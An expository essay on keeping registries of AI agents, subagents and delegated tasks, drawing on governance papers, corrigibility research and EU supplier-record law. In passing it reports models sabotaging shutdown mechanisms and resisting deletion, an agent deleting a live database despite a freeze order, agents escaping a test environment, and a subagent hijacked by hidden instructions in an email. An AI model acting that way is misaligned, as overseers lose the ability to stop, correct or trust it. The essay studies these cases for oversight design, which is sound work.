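# Registries of AI Agents and the Tasks Delegated to Them

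## What a registry of AI agents is and why anyone would keep one

A registry of AI agents is a maintained list of the agents acting for a person or organisation, each agent's tasks, and any other agents it has created. An AI agent here means an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by taking actions, such as sending email, running code or paying for things, rather than only answering questions. Many agents can start other agents. Keeping a list of them is clerical work, and an invented example shows why someone might do it.

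Suppose a furniture wholesaler wants new suppliers for 400 products. Its purchasing manager gives the job to an AI agent, with access to a company mailbox and a payment card for ordering samples. The agent splits the job by product category and starts twelve more agents. A few of those start their own agents to chase quotes, and one schedules a new agent to check prices every morning. A week later, the wholesaler signs with one big supplier, and the manager wants everything stopped. She closes the agent she started. She never knew how many others there were, so she can't tell whether they have stopped too, and some suppliers keep getting emails in the company's name.

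The wholesaler is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts and who is responsible for it. A running agent *spawns* a new agent when it starts one. The twelve agents that the manager's agent spawned are its *subagents*. Its *descendants* are those twelve, the agents they spawned, and so on down. The manager's own agent, at the top, is the *root agent*. The work the manager handed over on the first Monday is a *delegated task*, which has a purpose, limits and an end. Each subagent received a smaller one. The *registry* is the list that the principal, or some third party, treats as the authoritative record of the agents and their delegated tasks.

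The case assumes that some subagents can keep running after the root agent is closed. This can happen when they run on other machines, through other companies' software, or on a schedule that outlasts the agent that set it. If every subagent ran inside its parent's session and ended with it, closing the root agent would close them all, and the manager would hardly need a list.

### What the list is for

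A manager wants a registry of agents so that she can stop them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that stopping an agent from doing further harm may mean intervening on its subagents too, and that nobody had good methods for telling when an agent had created one. Agents have already done harm. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had got out of a test environment and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported that December.

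A registry can also help outsiders trace harm to someone accountable. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user who has an agent make scam phone calls. The agent creates subagents, possibly through several AI companies, and each subagent places calls through a telephone service. When victims complain, the police find that a subagent made the calls. The paper proposes giving each subagent an identifier linked to that of the agent that created it. The telephone company would store this identifier with its record of the call, and the police could follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

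According to the paper, police could perhaps find a scammer by tracing internet addresses, so these links might only save them time. A scammer can also pick an AI company that issues no identifiers, unless the telephone company refuses to connect calls without one. I expect such links to be more useful to a supplier who wants to know which wholesaler's agent ordered forty chairs than to a detective looking for a careful criminal.

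Even after every agent in the wholesaler's case has finished its work, the company would still have a problem if the payment card and mailbox password remained valid. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegating a job involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. When agent A delegates to B and B to C, a slight misreading of the original intent can pass down the line, with each agent carrying out its instruction without questioning it. By then, C may be able to spend the company's money even though nobody at the company has heard of C. A registry that records delegated tasks lets the principal find and withdraw any authority that is still outstanding.

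### Records that look like a registry

A registry is most easily confused with a log of actions. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues suggest in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in 2023, that users should get a ledger of their agent's actions, so that they can review them without having to approve each one. The purchasing manager could see in such a ledger that an agent emailed a supplier on Thursday. But to learn which agents are running now, she would have to match every start to a finish, and hope that every descendant wrote to the same ledger. Logs are at least easy to produce. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design AI agents to record their activities in detail automatically, which human agents don't do.

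A directory lists agents or services so that others can find and use them. Tomašev and colleagues include this function in their framework as capability lookup, because an agent needs to know who can do a job before delegating it. The entry for a translation agent describes what the agent can do, but doesn't show whether any copies of it are running, or how many.

A credential, such as a password or an API token (a string that a program sends to gain access), establishes a right to use a service. Chan and colleagues note that API tokens usually belong to a user or a device and don't identify an agent across services. User accounts only separate one user's AI activity from another's. If all the wholesaler's agents share one mailbox password, the mail provider sees them as one customer.

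Even a system called a registry may serve a different purpose. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype public registry that gives each AI contributor to scientific research a persistent identifier. The minimum record holds that identifier, the agent's name and type, the underlying model and its version, the human operator, and the works the agent contributed to. A journal editor could use it to find out who operates an agent that contributed to a paper. But the minimum record has no field for the agent's current task or the agents it has spawned, so it would be little help to someone trying to stop an agent and all its offshoots.

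### Where the idea comes from

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems", a white paper from OpenAI, is an early statement of the idea. It suggests giving each running instance of an agent a unique identifier, "similar to business registrations", with information on the user it acts for and whom to hold accountable, although it does not propose gathering this information into one list. The identifier is meant to deter misuse, since a criminal may be less willing to run a scam through an agent that can be traced to him. Shavit and colleagues would keep it optional in many settings because they worry about surveillance, but where money or private data is at stake, the other party could demand one before dealing with the agent. They also expect bad actors to forge identifiers, and concede that the scheme does not help victims who had no chance to identify the agent, such as the targets of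 a hacker whom an agent helped.

The white paper proposes a broader shutdown control than the manager's close button, one that lets the original user gracefully end every subagent the agent has spawned. In its example, a user stops an agent that has sent two of five meeting invitations, and a script prepared in advance warns the two people already invited that the meeting may not happen.

Users may be unwilling or unable to stop an agent, so the paper proposes that the company deploying it and the owner of the chips or data centre it runs on also be able to stop it. To do that, they may need to "maintain awareness of roughly what agentic AI jobs they are running", while taking care to protect privacy.

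The identifier, the shutdown that reaches every subagent and the hosts' rough awareness would together make up much of a registry. The paper leaves open how to achieve them, including how deployers can ensure that agents only spawn subagents that someone can turn off, and what information hosts should keep.

The two papers led by Chan partly describe what an entry would hold. The paper on visibility proposes attaching an "agent card" to an agent's identifier. The card could state the agent's goals, permissions and intended scope, and whether a user or another agent deployed it. The paper treats identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as complementary measures. It also warns that information about agents may amount to information about the people who use them.

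Chan and colleagues propose attaching an identifier to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user, though deciding what should count as one agent is harder than that. As a simple first test of whether such IDs are useful, they suggest that companies running AI systems link each ID to the IDs of the instances that created it and the instances it created. They acknowledge that a user who copies the contents of one session into a new one leaves no link between them, and that a user who combines two instances inside his own software creates a third system that neither company can see. They recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

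An ID travels with its agent, so anyone who encounters the agent can learn about it from the ID. But the purchasing manager needs to find agents that she has not encountered and that nobody has complained about. For that, someone has to keep a registry, which is an up-to-date collection of agent IDs in one place.

The demand that shutting down an AI agent should also shut down its subagents is older than the language models that today's agents run on. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. One of their conditions is that the system preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, "even as the system creates new subsystems or self-modifies". They write that a corrigible agent may therefore create new agents only if those are corrigible too.

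They tried to write down a version of this for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent picks the actions that score highest on a utility function $U$, a numerical rating of outcomes. The natural attempt sets $U$ to the ordinary goal, $U_N$, unless somebody presses the button, in which case it sets $U$ to a second function, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. If that reward is too low, the highest-scoring plan may be to keep people away from the button, and if it is too high, the plan may be to get them to press it. In the simplest version of the model, setting the reward equal to the best score available with the button unpressed removes both incentives.

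A separate requirement on the list is that $U$ give the agent reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met every requirement.

Researchers have since made progress. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes rating each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the system had rejected updates, so the system gains nothing by resisting them. In navigation puzzles and in tests with language models writing code, systems with goals modified this way accepted being shut down or having their goals changed, and still performed well when no update came.

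A registry lets people know which agents exist, whereas corrigibility is about how an agent behaves when someone tries to stop it. If every agent reliably passed a stop command on to everything it had spawned, a manager could send one message to the root agent without consulting a registry. She needs the registry in case an agent in the middle has crashed or been hijacked, and to check that the message arrived.

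### How many agents there are to list

In 2023 Shavit and colleagues described increasingly agentic systems as "on the horizon". By 2026 some projects were using hundreds or thousands of agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof, also written out for the proof checker Lean, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Mathematicians had been asking whether they can for about ninety years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the effort used 10,000 agents over 88 hours. CNN reported in October 2026 that about 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours in the project behind Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

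Customers can also buy systems that run many agents at once. Since October 2026 a lead agent in Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents has been able to split work among up to 1,000 subagents at once, according to Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a report in The Decoder. The summary also reports that in Anthropic's tests a single agent found at most 27 of 70 bugs hidden in a body of code, while a team of agents consistently found 66. Google offers a comparable command in its programming tool Antigravity. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes named agents that divide a task and coordinate on a shared message board.

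Extending these figures in a straight line would be a mistake. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), published two weeks after that summary, advises developers on when to use fewer subagents and fold their work back into the main agent. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly add speed, and that their help with harder problems falls off very quickly. He may well be right about what agents can achieve, but a principal with many easy jobs still has reason to run many agents, and has to account for all of them, however simple their work.

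Ordinary runs also probably need a registry more than the record runs do, since a laboratory that plans a run of 10,000 agents has engineers watching it. *79 Claude Code subagents shared one git checkout with no worktrees* (rulestack, 2026), a programmer's post about keeping agents from overwriting one another's files, describes a more ordinary case. On 10 November 2026, between 16:08 and 18:10, 79 subagents ran under a single session of Anthropic's coding tool, an average of one every minute and a half. Tomašev and colleagues call it crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. Whatever that number is, a person writing register entries by hand would not have kept up with that session.

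## Deciding what counts as one agent and which agents need an entry

Some registries would list the 79 subagents in that coding session as one entry and others as 79, depending on what the registry's keeper counts as one agent. This choice matters most when someone wants to stop an agent, because they can single out only those with their own entries.

### Six things a registry could count

The coarsest technical unit is the model, the trained network that an agent runs on. If a developer announces a dangerous fault in a model, the furniture wholesaler can use a list of models to check whether it has a problem, but the purchasing manager can't use that list to find out which agent is emailing suppliers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls a fingerprint of a model's weights a "partial identifier", because all agents started from the same release share it. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*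 (2026) adds that one model can support many personas, and that two agents with the same persona can accumulate different memories.

A deployed configuration is a model with the instructions, tools and permissions it needs for a particular job. Microsoft uses roughly this unit in Entra Agent ID, its system for giving AI agents accounts on a company's network. An administrator creates a "blueprint", a template that holds credentials, and uses it to make one identity for each "logical agent". In Microsoft's example, a retailer uses one blueprint to make separate identities for its store inventory, product comparison and supplier inventory agents. According to Microsoft, each identity has a named business owner, and disabling the blueprint prevents all its identities from signing in. A list of configurations therefore shows what each kind of agent may do and who is responsible for it, but not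 how many copies, if any, are running.

A registry has to list running instances to show how many agents are running and which of them sent a particular email. Chan and colleagues want IDs assigned at this level. They compare an instance's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 even if it leads to information about all of them. A list of instances alone doesn't show why any of them is running, and it can get very long.

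A session is one continuous exchange with an agent, such as a chat. With a simple chatbot, session and instance are nearly the same, but they differ once an agent has saved memory. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, gives each agent 32 conversations that start afresh but draw on the same stored files. A registry of sessions would list that agent 32 times, but the 79 coding subagents only once. Session records are still useful for finding the conversation that led to a particular message.

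A list of delegated tasks shows what work is still going on in the company's name, which is probably what the purchasing manager would want to know first. If one agent crashes and another takes over, the task's entry stays the same. But she can stop a task only by stopping the agents working on it, so she has to know which ones they are. An agent started by an intruder wouldn't appear on the list at all.

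The last option is a single entry for all of the principal's agents, which records only that the company runs agents and whom to contact. An outsider with a complaint may need little more than that, but the company learns nothing about its own agents from it.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) divides the problem of identifying AIs in two. "Thin" identity ties every action of an AI to a human principal. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into separate, lasting agents, each with stable and coherent goals. One entry per fleet would supply thin identity, as long as people could trace each action to the right entry. None of the six units supplies thick identity, because a thousand instances may share one goal and two copies may have different goals.

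The three authors want thick identity because they want the law to apply to AI agents directly. They accept that holding people responsible often works, but someone who deploys an agent with due care may still be unable to predict what it will do, and supervising every step would cost more than the agent saves. They compare such an agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If the law could punish only Walmart, the employee, who alone knew of the plan and could easily have dropped it, would have no legal reason to do so. AI agents also adjust their behaviour in response to costs and obstacles, whether or not they feel anything, so the authors conclude that a penalty that sets back an agent's goals should change what it does.

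But the penalty has to fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine that Anna, one of two identical twins, gets the blame whenever she or her sister Betty does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. Suppose instead that both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then willingly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to punish both to deter either. So the law must treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, although only their goals have changed.

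This is a good argument about deterrence, but it applies much less to a registry meant for shutting agents down. The purchasing manager wants both twins out of the company mailbox, and she can remove them without knowing whether they share a goal. Mistaken shutdowns also do less harm than mistaken punishments. If the law punishes the wrong twin, the guilty one carries on, whereas stopping one agent too many usually leaves some work unfinished.

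Agents' goals matter to a person who stops one agent if another agent can restart it. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. If so, it would help to know which agents would act to keep which others running.

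But nobody can reliably determine this by examining an agent. Arbel and colleagues concede that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. Training can also change what a model treats as itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports on versions of five models trained to identify with their weights together with their tools, access and memory. These versions rejected the deletion of their parameters in 19 to 70% of responses, and in four of the five models they did so less often than versions trained to identify with the weights alone. A registry based on what a model treats as itself would need revising after every round of training. It is more practical to record which agents can start which others, and who holds the passwords.

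*How to Count AIs* proposes a remedy that also avoids reading goals. Each AI would act through an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, with an entry in a public registry. The AIs in charge of an A-corp's money would have reason to share control only with AIs whose goals match theirs, and A-corps that chose badly would go broke. The paper predicts that, over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent. Shutting that agent down would then mean dissolving the A-corp, not just closing one instance. The paper acknowledges that this is not a complete definition of shutdown. It is of little use to the wholesaler, who needs the emails to stop this afternoon, because dissolving a company doesn't end a process that already has the mailbox password.

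### One request, counted six ways

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. Claude offers to improve a user's slow home internet connection, the user accepts, and Claude spawns seventeen copies of itself. Some copies measure the network and others consult a service based on GPT-7, while a cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents probes the router and surveys nearby access points. Alexa, which runs the home's automations, coordinates with them. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, an outside mapping service, and something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the routings. Nobody claims that agent as their own, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

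| Unit | Entries | What the number depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 or more | Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen, plus whatever Alexa and MeshBoost run on |
| Deployed configuration | 5 or more | One for each product, and more if the Claude copies have different permissions |
| Running instance | At least 23 | 18 Claudes, two or more Qwens, and at least one each for GPT-7, Alexa and MeshBoost |
| Session | 4 or more | Whether the copies and the Qwens share the first Claude's session |
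| Delegated task | 1, or at least 18 | Whether each part that Claude hands on counts as a task |
| Principal's fleet | 1 for the household | Other companies answer for MeshBoost and the GPT-7 service |

The unclaimed Claude may be one of the household's eighteen or may come from outside the household. Only a list of instances could settle this, and only if an outsider couldn't copy an identifier from it. Even a perfect household list would leave out MeshBoost's agents, which the user can't stop.

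In the A-corp version of the story, the first Claude gives each copy a signed token. One token lets Instance #1 inspect the network settings but not change them, and another lets Instance #12 spend up to $100. A bank only has to check the token, and Arbel and colleagues see an advantage in nobody having to count or track the AIs. But a list of the tokens would give a fairly accurate count of the copies, as long as no copy passed its token to another.

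### Whether identical copies need separate entries

Microsoft advises against giving each copy of the same agent its own identity, calling the number of copies "a runtime concern, not an identity concern". According to its design guide, separate identities for identical copies add overhead without improving audit, access control or accountability. Microsoft considers separate identities appropriate when agents have different responsibilities or when a company needs to trace actions to a particular agent. For agents that handle very many short-lived meetings or documents, it recommends shared identities, with session identifiers inside the application to distinguish interactions.

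*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and colleagues, starts from how copies of an agent can come to differ. One may get different instructions from its user, another may malfunction, and an attacker may hijack a third. The paper compares an agent's ID to the number an operating system gives each running process, which lets an administrator restrict the process causing trouble.

Suppose a supplier's reply contains hidden instructions that take over the ninth of the wholesaler's twelve subagents. If all twelve share an account, the manager can only cut off all of them or none. She could stop the ninth and let the other eleven finish if each had its own entry and could be stopped separately. Microsoft is right about permissions, since identical copies need the same ones. But it goes too far on accountability, because a log that lists only the shared account can't show which copy went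 wrong. Microsoft's own session identifiers would have to provide that information.

Assigning identifiers to agents doesn't guarantee that copies of an agent have different ones. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) points out that if someone copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies contain the same identifier. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying the identifier to particular hardware. An entry should therefore record where an instance is running as well as its identifier.

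For a registry meant for shutting agents down, the best unit is probably the smallest thing that somebody can stop separately. Seventeen copies that run inside their parent's process and end with it can share one entry, but if each runs on its own server, each needs its own entry. Every entry also records the task and the principal, so the manager can find all the agents on one job.

### Forks, merges and other hard cases

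Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists, say that agent IDs must handle forking, cloning and merging, track an agent's genealogy, and work for agents that exist for "20 milliseconds or 20 years". Most of these problems don't arise when a population register lists people.

A fork happens when somebody copies an agent partway through its work and both copies carry on. A small example is asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer and then continuing from both versions. The registry's keeper doesn't have to decide which copy is the original, because either can go on sending email after the other has stopped. Chan and colleagues would give each branch its own ID and a link to their common ancestor. Zhao and Zhao distinguish replicas, which run at the same time from one saved state, from forks, which somebody governs independently after the split. If the wholesaler's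 sales department takes a copy of the purchasing agent for its own use, the copy needs a new entry and a new person responsible for it.

Merges are harder. In an example from Chan and colleagues, two users' agents debate a question inside a shared program, which gives both users the result. The paper treats the combination as a new instance because the two original agents can continue alongside it. That makes three entries, and the third has two parents. A registry that allows only one parent and one principal for each agent can't record it. If the two users work for different companies, they also have to agree on who may stop the merged agent.

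An agent resumed from saved memory after a month can keep its old entry. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest this because the agent's earlier incidents may help to explain its behaviour. Zhao and Zhao also treat it as the same agent if it returns with the same identity, memory and code. The agent had no process to stop during that month, so a registry that listed only running instances would have dropped it. The wholesaler's price checker also has no process running for most of every day. Its entry should stay on the list, marked as dormant, with a note of the schedule that starts it, because the manager has to cancel that schedule to stop it. If someone loads the same saved memory twice, the second copy is a fork.

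The papers disagree about whether an agent remains the same agent when its underlying model is replaced. Chan and colleagues build an identifier from a system part and an instance part, and would change the system part when the model changes. Zhao and Zhao treat the model as a replaceable component. They used their software, Enoch, to move a working agent to a new host, from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and to a different chat service. The agent kept its identity, memory and past task numbers. In a supervised test, work passed from Codex to another system and back five times, each time on the first attempt. Zhao and Zhao don't claim that the agent behaved the same afterwards, and *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* notes that a new model may use the same memories differently.

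A registry can satisfy both if the entry keeps its number and lists each model with its dates. People can then trace the agent from a developer's warning about a faulty model or from the old number in a supplier's complaint. The move also creates a risk, because the old copy may still be running. Enoch blocks the old copy before the new one starts work, but Zhao and Zhao say this does not protect against a detached copy that has its own working credentials.

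No person can stop a subagent that lives for 20 milliseconds. Arbel and colleagues expect a check against their public registry to take 100 to 300 milliseconds, long enough for five to fifteen such subagents to run one after another. Setting up accounts for them would also be slow. In its design guide, Microsoft warns of unpredictable delays when software creates temporary identities during a task. Microsoft also warns that requests made in quick succession may fail. It makes more sense for the parent's entry to cover these subagents and keep a running total. That exemption has to end if a subagent starts something that lasts. Otherwise, the subagent could leave behind a permanent agent that nobody can connect to the wholesaler.

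### Which agents need an entry

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, reserves the word "agent" for systems that plan, act, observe the outcome and repeat. Software that translates an email in response to a single request has no such loop, so it needs no entry. Even so, a registry that lists every true agent may make the few that matter hard to find.

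A registry can shorten its list by requiring entries only for agents that run longer than a set time, such as ten minutes. Software can apply this rule without human judgement. However, the rule exempts every agent that does something irreversible in less time, such as making a payment. It also exempts chains of agents in which each one starts its successor after nine minutes and then ends, though such a chain could keep a job going for a year.

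Rules based on permissions target agents that could do damage. Hadfield and colleagues point out that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and would similarly require more of an agent before it opened an account, rented AI chips or synthesised biological materials. Such a rule covers the agent with the wholesaler's payment card but not agents that only gather information, like the Qwens whose data fed into the illegal routing. It also relies on a record of what somebody allowed the agent to do. That record would not have shown that the agents in the wifi story got onto other networks by entering default passwords.

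A third kind of rule depends on whether an agent acts outside the organisation. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A registry could require entries only for agents that operate beyond the first kind of system, where a company can no longer fix everything itself. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for AIs that take public-facing actions or, in a lighter version, only for those in high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. Rules like these would leave out agents that cause damage inside the organisation. The same paper cites an AI coding assistant that in 2025 deleted a company's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to freeze all changes. The rules would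 also leave out an internal agent that tells a registered mail agent what to write.

A rule could instead require an entry for any agent that can spawn other agents. It would exempt an agent that can't, even if that agent held the payment card. But every unlisted agent would have a listed parent. Under the other rules, one exempt agent can spawn unlisted agents that go on to spawn more.

The wholesaler would do best to combine them and require an entry for any agent that can start another agent, spend money, contact outsiders, change important records or keep running after its parent stops. All twelve subagents that write to suppliers would then need an entry, but a subagent that only sorts quotes and stops when its parent does would not.

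*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would register every agent that acts in "consequential activity", preferably at its creation, because an agent registered later has no record of who authorised its earlier acts. But an agent that only reads catalogues at first may later be given a payment card. It is safer to decide whether an agent needs an entry by what it can do than by what it has done so far, and to review the decision whenever somebody widens its permissions.

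### Splitting work to stay below the threshold

People may divide things up to stay below a threshold. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report. Suppose the wholesaler requires an entry for any agent that may spend more than $500. One agent with a $6,000 budget for samples would need an entry, but twelve agents with $500 each would not. In general, a budget of $B$ avoids the requirement under a limit of $T$ per agent if at least $B/T$ agents share it equally.

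The cost of setting up each new company discourages firms from splitting into many. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage AIs from creating an A-corp for every instance, and note that AT&T has not spun off millions of subsidiaries. A new instance of an agent, however, costs almost nothing. Sound security practice can also put agents below any threshold based on lifetime, even when no one is trying to evade the rule. Microsoft describes temporary identities that get their permissions for one task and disappear afterwards, so that a break-in can do damage only while the task lasts.

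One remedy is to apply the threshold to the combined spending limits and running times of all agents descended from one root agent. Twelve agents with $500 each then count as $6,000, and a series of agents that work in turn for a year counts as a year. Setting a total for the root agent and having each new subagent use up part of it is easier than adding up individual limits, because a sum can include only known agents and the small ones don't need entries. The root agent's entry then shows the full amount even if the subagents have no entries.

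Not every agent that can spend money needs an entry, because a budget can be split among agents. But if twelve agents hold the password to a mailbox, each of them can use the whole mailbox, so every agent with access that can't be split needs an entry.

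## Recording delegated tasks down the whole chain

Once the wholesaler has decided which agents need an entry, it has to decide what each entry should contain. The purchasing manager needed to know not only which agents existed but also who had started each one and why, what it could use and how to switch it off, even for agents she had never dealt with herself. Companies have the same difficulty when their suppliers hire other suppliers, and European law requires many companies to keep records down the chain.

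### Sub-processors in data-protection law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller. A firm that handles the data for a controller is a processor, and a firm that the processor hires to help is a sub-processor. Suppose the wholesaler pays a mailing company to send its newsletter to customers. The mailing company stores their addresses with a cloud host, and the cloud host pays a support firm whose staff can open the files. All three firms can now read the addresses, though the wholesaler signed a contract only with the mailing company.

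Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the mailing company needs the wholesaler's written authorisation before it brings in the cloud host. The wholesaler can authorise a particular firm for a particular job, and a request it doesn't answer in time then counts as refused. It can instead give a general authorisation, but the mailing company must then announce each change of sub-processor in advance and give the wholesaler time to object. Either way, the mailing company must bind the cloud host to the same data-protection duties it accepted, and the cloud host must do the same with the support firm. If the cloud host fails in those duties, the mailing company is liable to the wholesaler.

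Article 30 requires controllers to keep a written record of what they do with personal data. The record gives the purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, the kinds of recipients and, where possible, the time limits for deleting the data. Processors keep a shorter record of the work they do for each controller. The controller's record is closer than a supplier list to a list of delegated tasks, because it includes what the work is for. But a controller may describe recipients by category, so the wholesaler could write "hosting companies" without naming one.

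In 2024 the Danish data-protection authority asked whether a controller must identify every firm down the chain or only the first line of sub-processors. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, answered in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) that the controller must identify them all. The controller should keep each firm's name, address and contact person, and a description of its work, available at all times, however low the risk.

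The EDPB conceded that the GDPR does not state this explicitly, and inferred it from a controller's other duties. People may ask a controller who has received their data, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that they generally have a right to the recipients' actual names. A controller also has to react quickly when a firm far down the chain suffers a data breach. In a footnote, the EDPB adds that if one firm in the chain goes bankrupt or stops answering, the controller may need to contact another. Similarly, if an agent in the middle of the chain crashed, the purchasing manager might need to reach the agents below it.

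The EDPB is less strict about checking. The processor has to collect the information and keep it up to date, and the controller may rely on it, asking for more if something looks incomplete or the risk is high. The controller doesn't have to read every contract further down the chain, but should have a process for checking a sample. The same approach would suit agents. The wholesaler could list every agent that needs an entry and inspect a sample of the entries, with more checks on agents that can spend money.

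Most customers encounter this system as a web page where the software company lists each sub-processor's name, location and job. They can typically sign up for emails about changes. Customers often have a few weeks to object to a new firm, but if the software company insists on using it, they may have little choice but to cancel. According to the EDPB, the processor must actively tell customers about changes, so editing the page is not enough. These lists tend to include only the firms that the software company hired itself, so the mailing company's page would show the cloud host but probably not the support firm.

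A list of sub-processors can't serve as a registry of agents, because each sub-processor is a separate firm. A single entry for an AI company could cover ten agents or ten thousand, and it wouldn't change as agents were added or removed.

Notice periods of several weeks are also no use for agents that run for minutes, and no manager could have approved the 79 coding subagents one by one. A general authorisation would work better, where the manager approves in advance the kinds of subagent that the root agent may start and sets limits on spending and access. Any request outside those limits would wait for her answer, and would be treated as refused if she didn't give one.

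### The EU's register of technology suppliers

Since January 2025 the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU to keep a register of all their contracts for computing services. The firms submit it to their supervisors at least once a year, partly so that supervisors can find suppliers on which much of the financial system depends. According to *DORA-update 7* (2026), a report by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, European supervisors have used the registers to designate nineteen critical suppliers, which they now oversee directly.

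Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting*, a compliance guide, explains that financial firms must also give each supplier a rank. A supplier that contracts directly with the bank gets rank 1, its subcontractor gets rank 2, and so on. The official template also has a field for the firm that receives each subcontractor's services, because ranks alone don't show which rank 2 supplier a rank 3 supplier works for. A computer can then check that each supplier ranks one step below the firm it serves.

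The register doesn't cover the whole chain. Firms have to list only subcontractors that are material and support a critical or important function, according to *The DORA Register of Information*, a guide by the consultancy Projective Group. For those functions, a financial firm must also assess whether its main supplier can identify its entire chain of subcontractors, as the law firm Annerton's *DORA Monitor* (2025) points out. It makes sense to ask this before signing a contract, because the bank has no direct dealings with a firm four contracts away. The wholesaler could ask an AI company the same question about subagents.

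In 2024, before the duty took effect, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities held a trial run. About 1,000 firms volunteered to fill in the templates, and the authorities ran 116 data-quality checks on the registers. Only 6.5% of registers passed every check, according to the summary the authorities published that December, and half of the rest failed fewer than five.

Passing all 116 checks is a demanding standard. A register with a 97.7% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, would pass them all only about 6.5% of the time. So the 93.5% of registers that failed may still have been useful. But half of them had five or more faults, too many to be occasional slips.

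Firms have since done better, though on an easier test. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which collects the registers, accepted 40% of those from firms supervised by the Dutch regulator AFM in 2025 and 94% in 2026. AFM attributes the improvement partly to experience, and reports that many firms had hired outside help with the file format. In 2026, AFM also let firms resubmit as often as they needed.

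The 6.5% and 94% figures can't be compared directly, because the EBA accepts files that contain errors. In the EBA's *Observations from RoI reporting testing* (2025), missing mandatory values were among the most common errors but did not lead to rejection. Broken links between tables did, and they came first on the list. A link breaks when a row refers to something that has no row of its own, such as when a contract names a supplier that is missing from the table of suppliers. An agent registry has the same fault when an entry names a parent that isn't in the registry.

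A complete form can also contain meaningless entries. The EBA announced extra content checks for the 2026 round, and the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* passes on two examples of what they would catch: a supplier called "not applicable", and the code 9999999DUMMY99999999 in the field for a supplier's ultimate parent company. Some people would no doubt fill in an agent registry the same way, with "admin" as the owner and "run task" as the purpose. Software can at least reject an owner who isn't in the staff directory.

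Some of the gaps were not the banks' fault. AFME, a trade association for banks, complained in *DORA Register of Information* (2025) that the register required an identification code that suppliers had no duty to obtain. Some supervisors had also rejected files before reviewing them in full. AFME has an interest in lighter reporting, but its request that supervisors allow missing codes to be fixed later was reasonable.

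Leniency makes even more sense for agents. A bank can correct a rejected register and resend it, but an agent whose entry is refused over a missing field may start anyway and run unlisted. Unless the registry can also prevent the agent from starting, it should issue an identifier itself and accept the entry, marked as incomplete.

### A register of tasks in clinical trials

Hospitals that run clinical trials record which people may do which jobs, which a bank's register of suppliers does not show. The doctor in charge of a trial at a hospital, called the investigator, hands parts of the work to nurses, pharmacists and technicians. Under ICH E6, the international guideline for clinical trials (third revision, 2025), the investigator must keep a record of the people and organisations to whom she has delegated significant trial activities. She must still supervise the work and remains responsible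 for it. The records should be in proportion to the importance of the activity, and may not be needed for work that is part of routine care.

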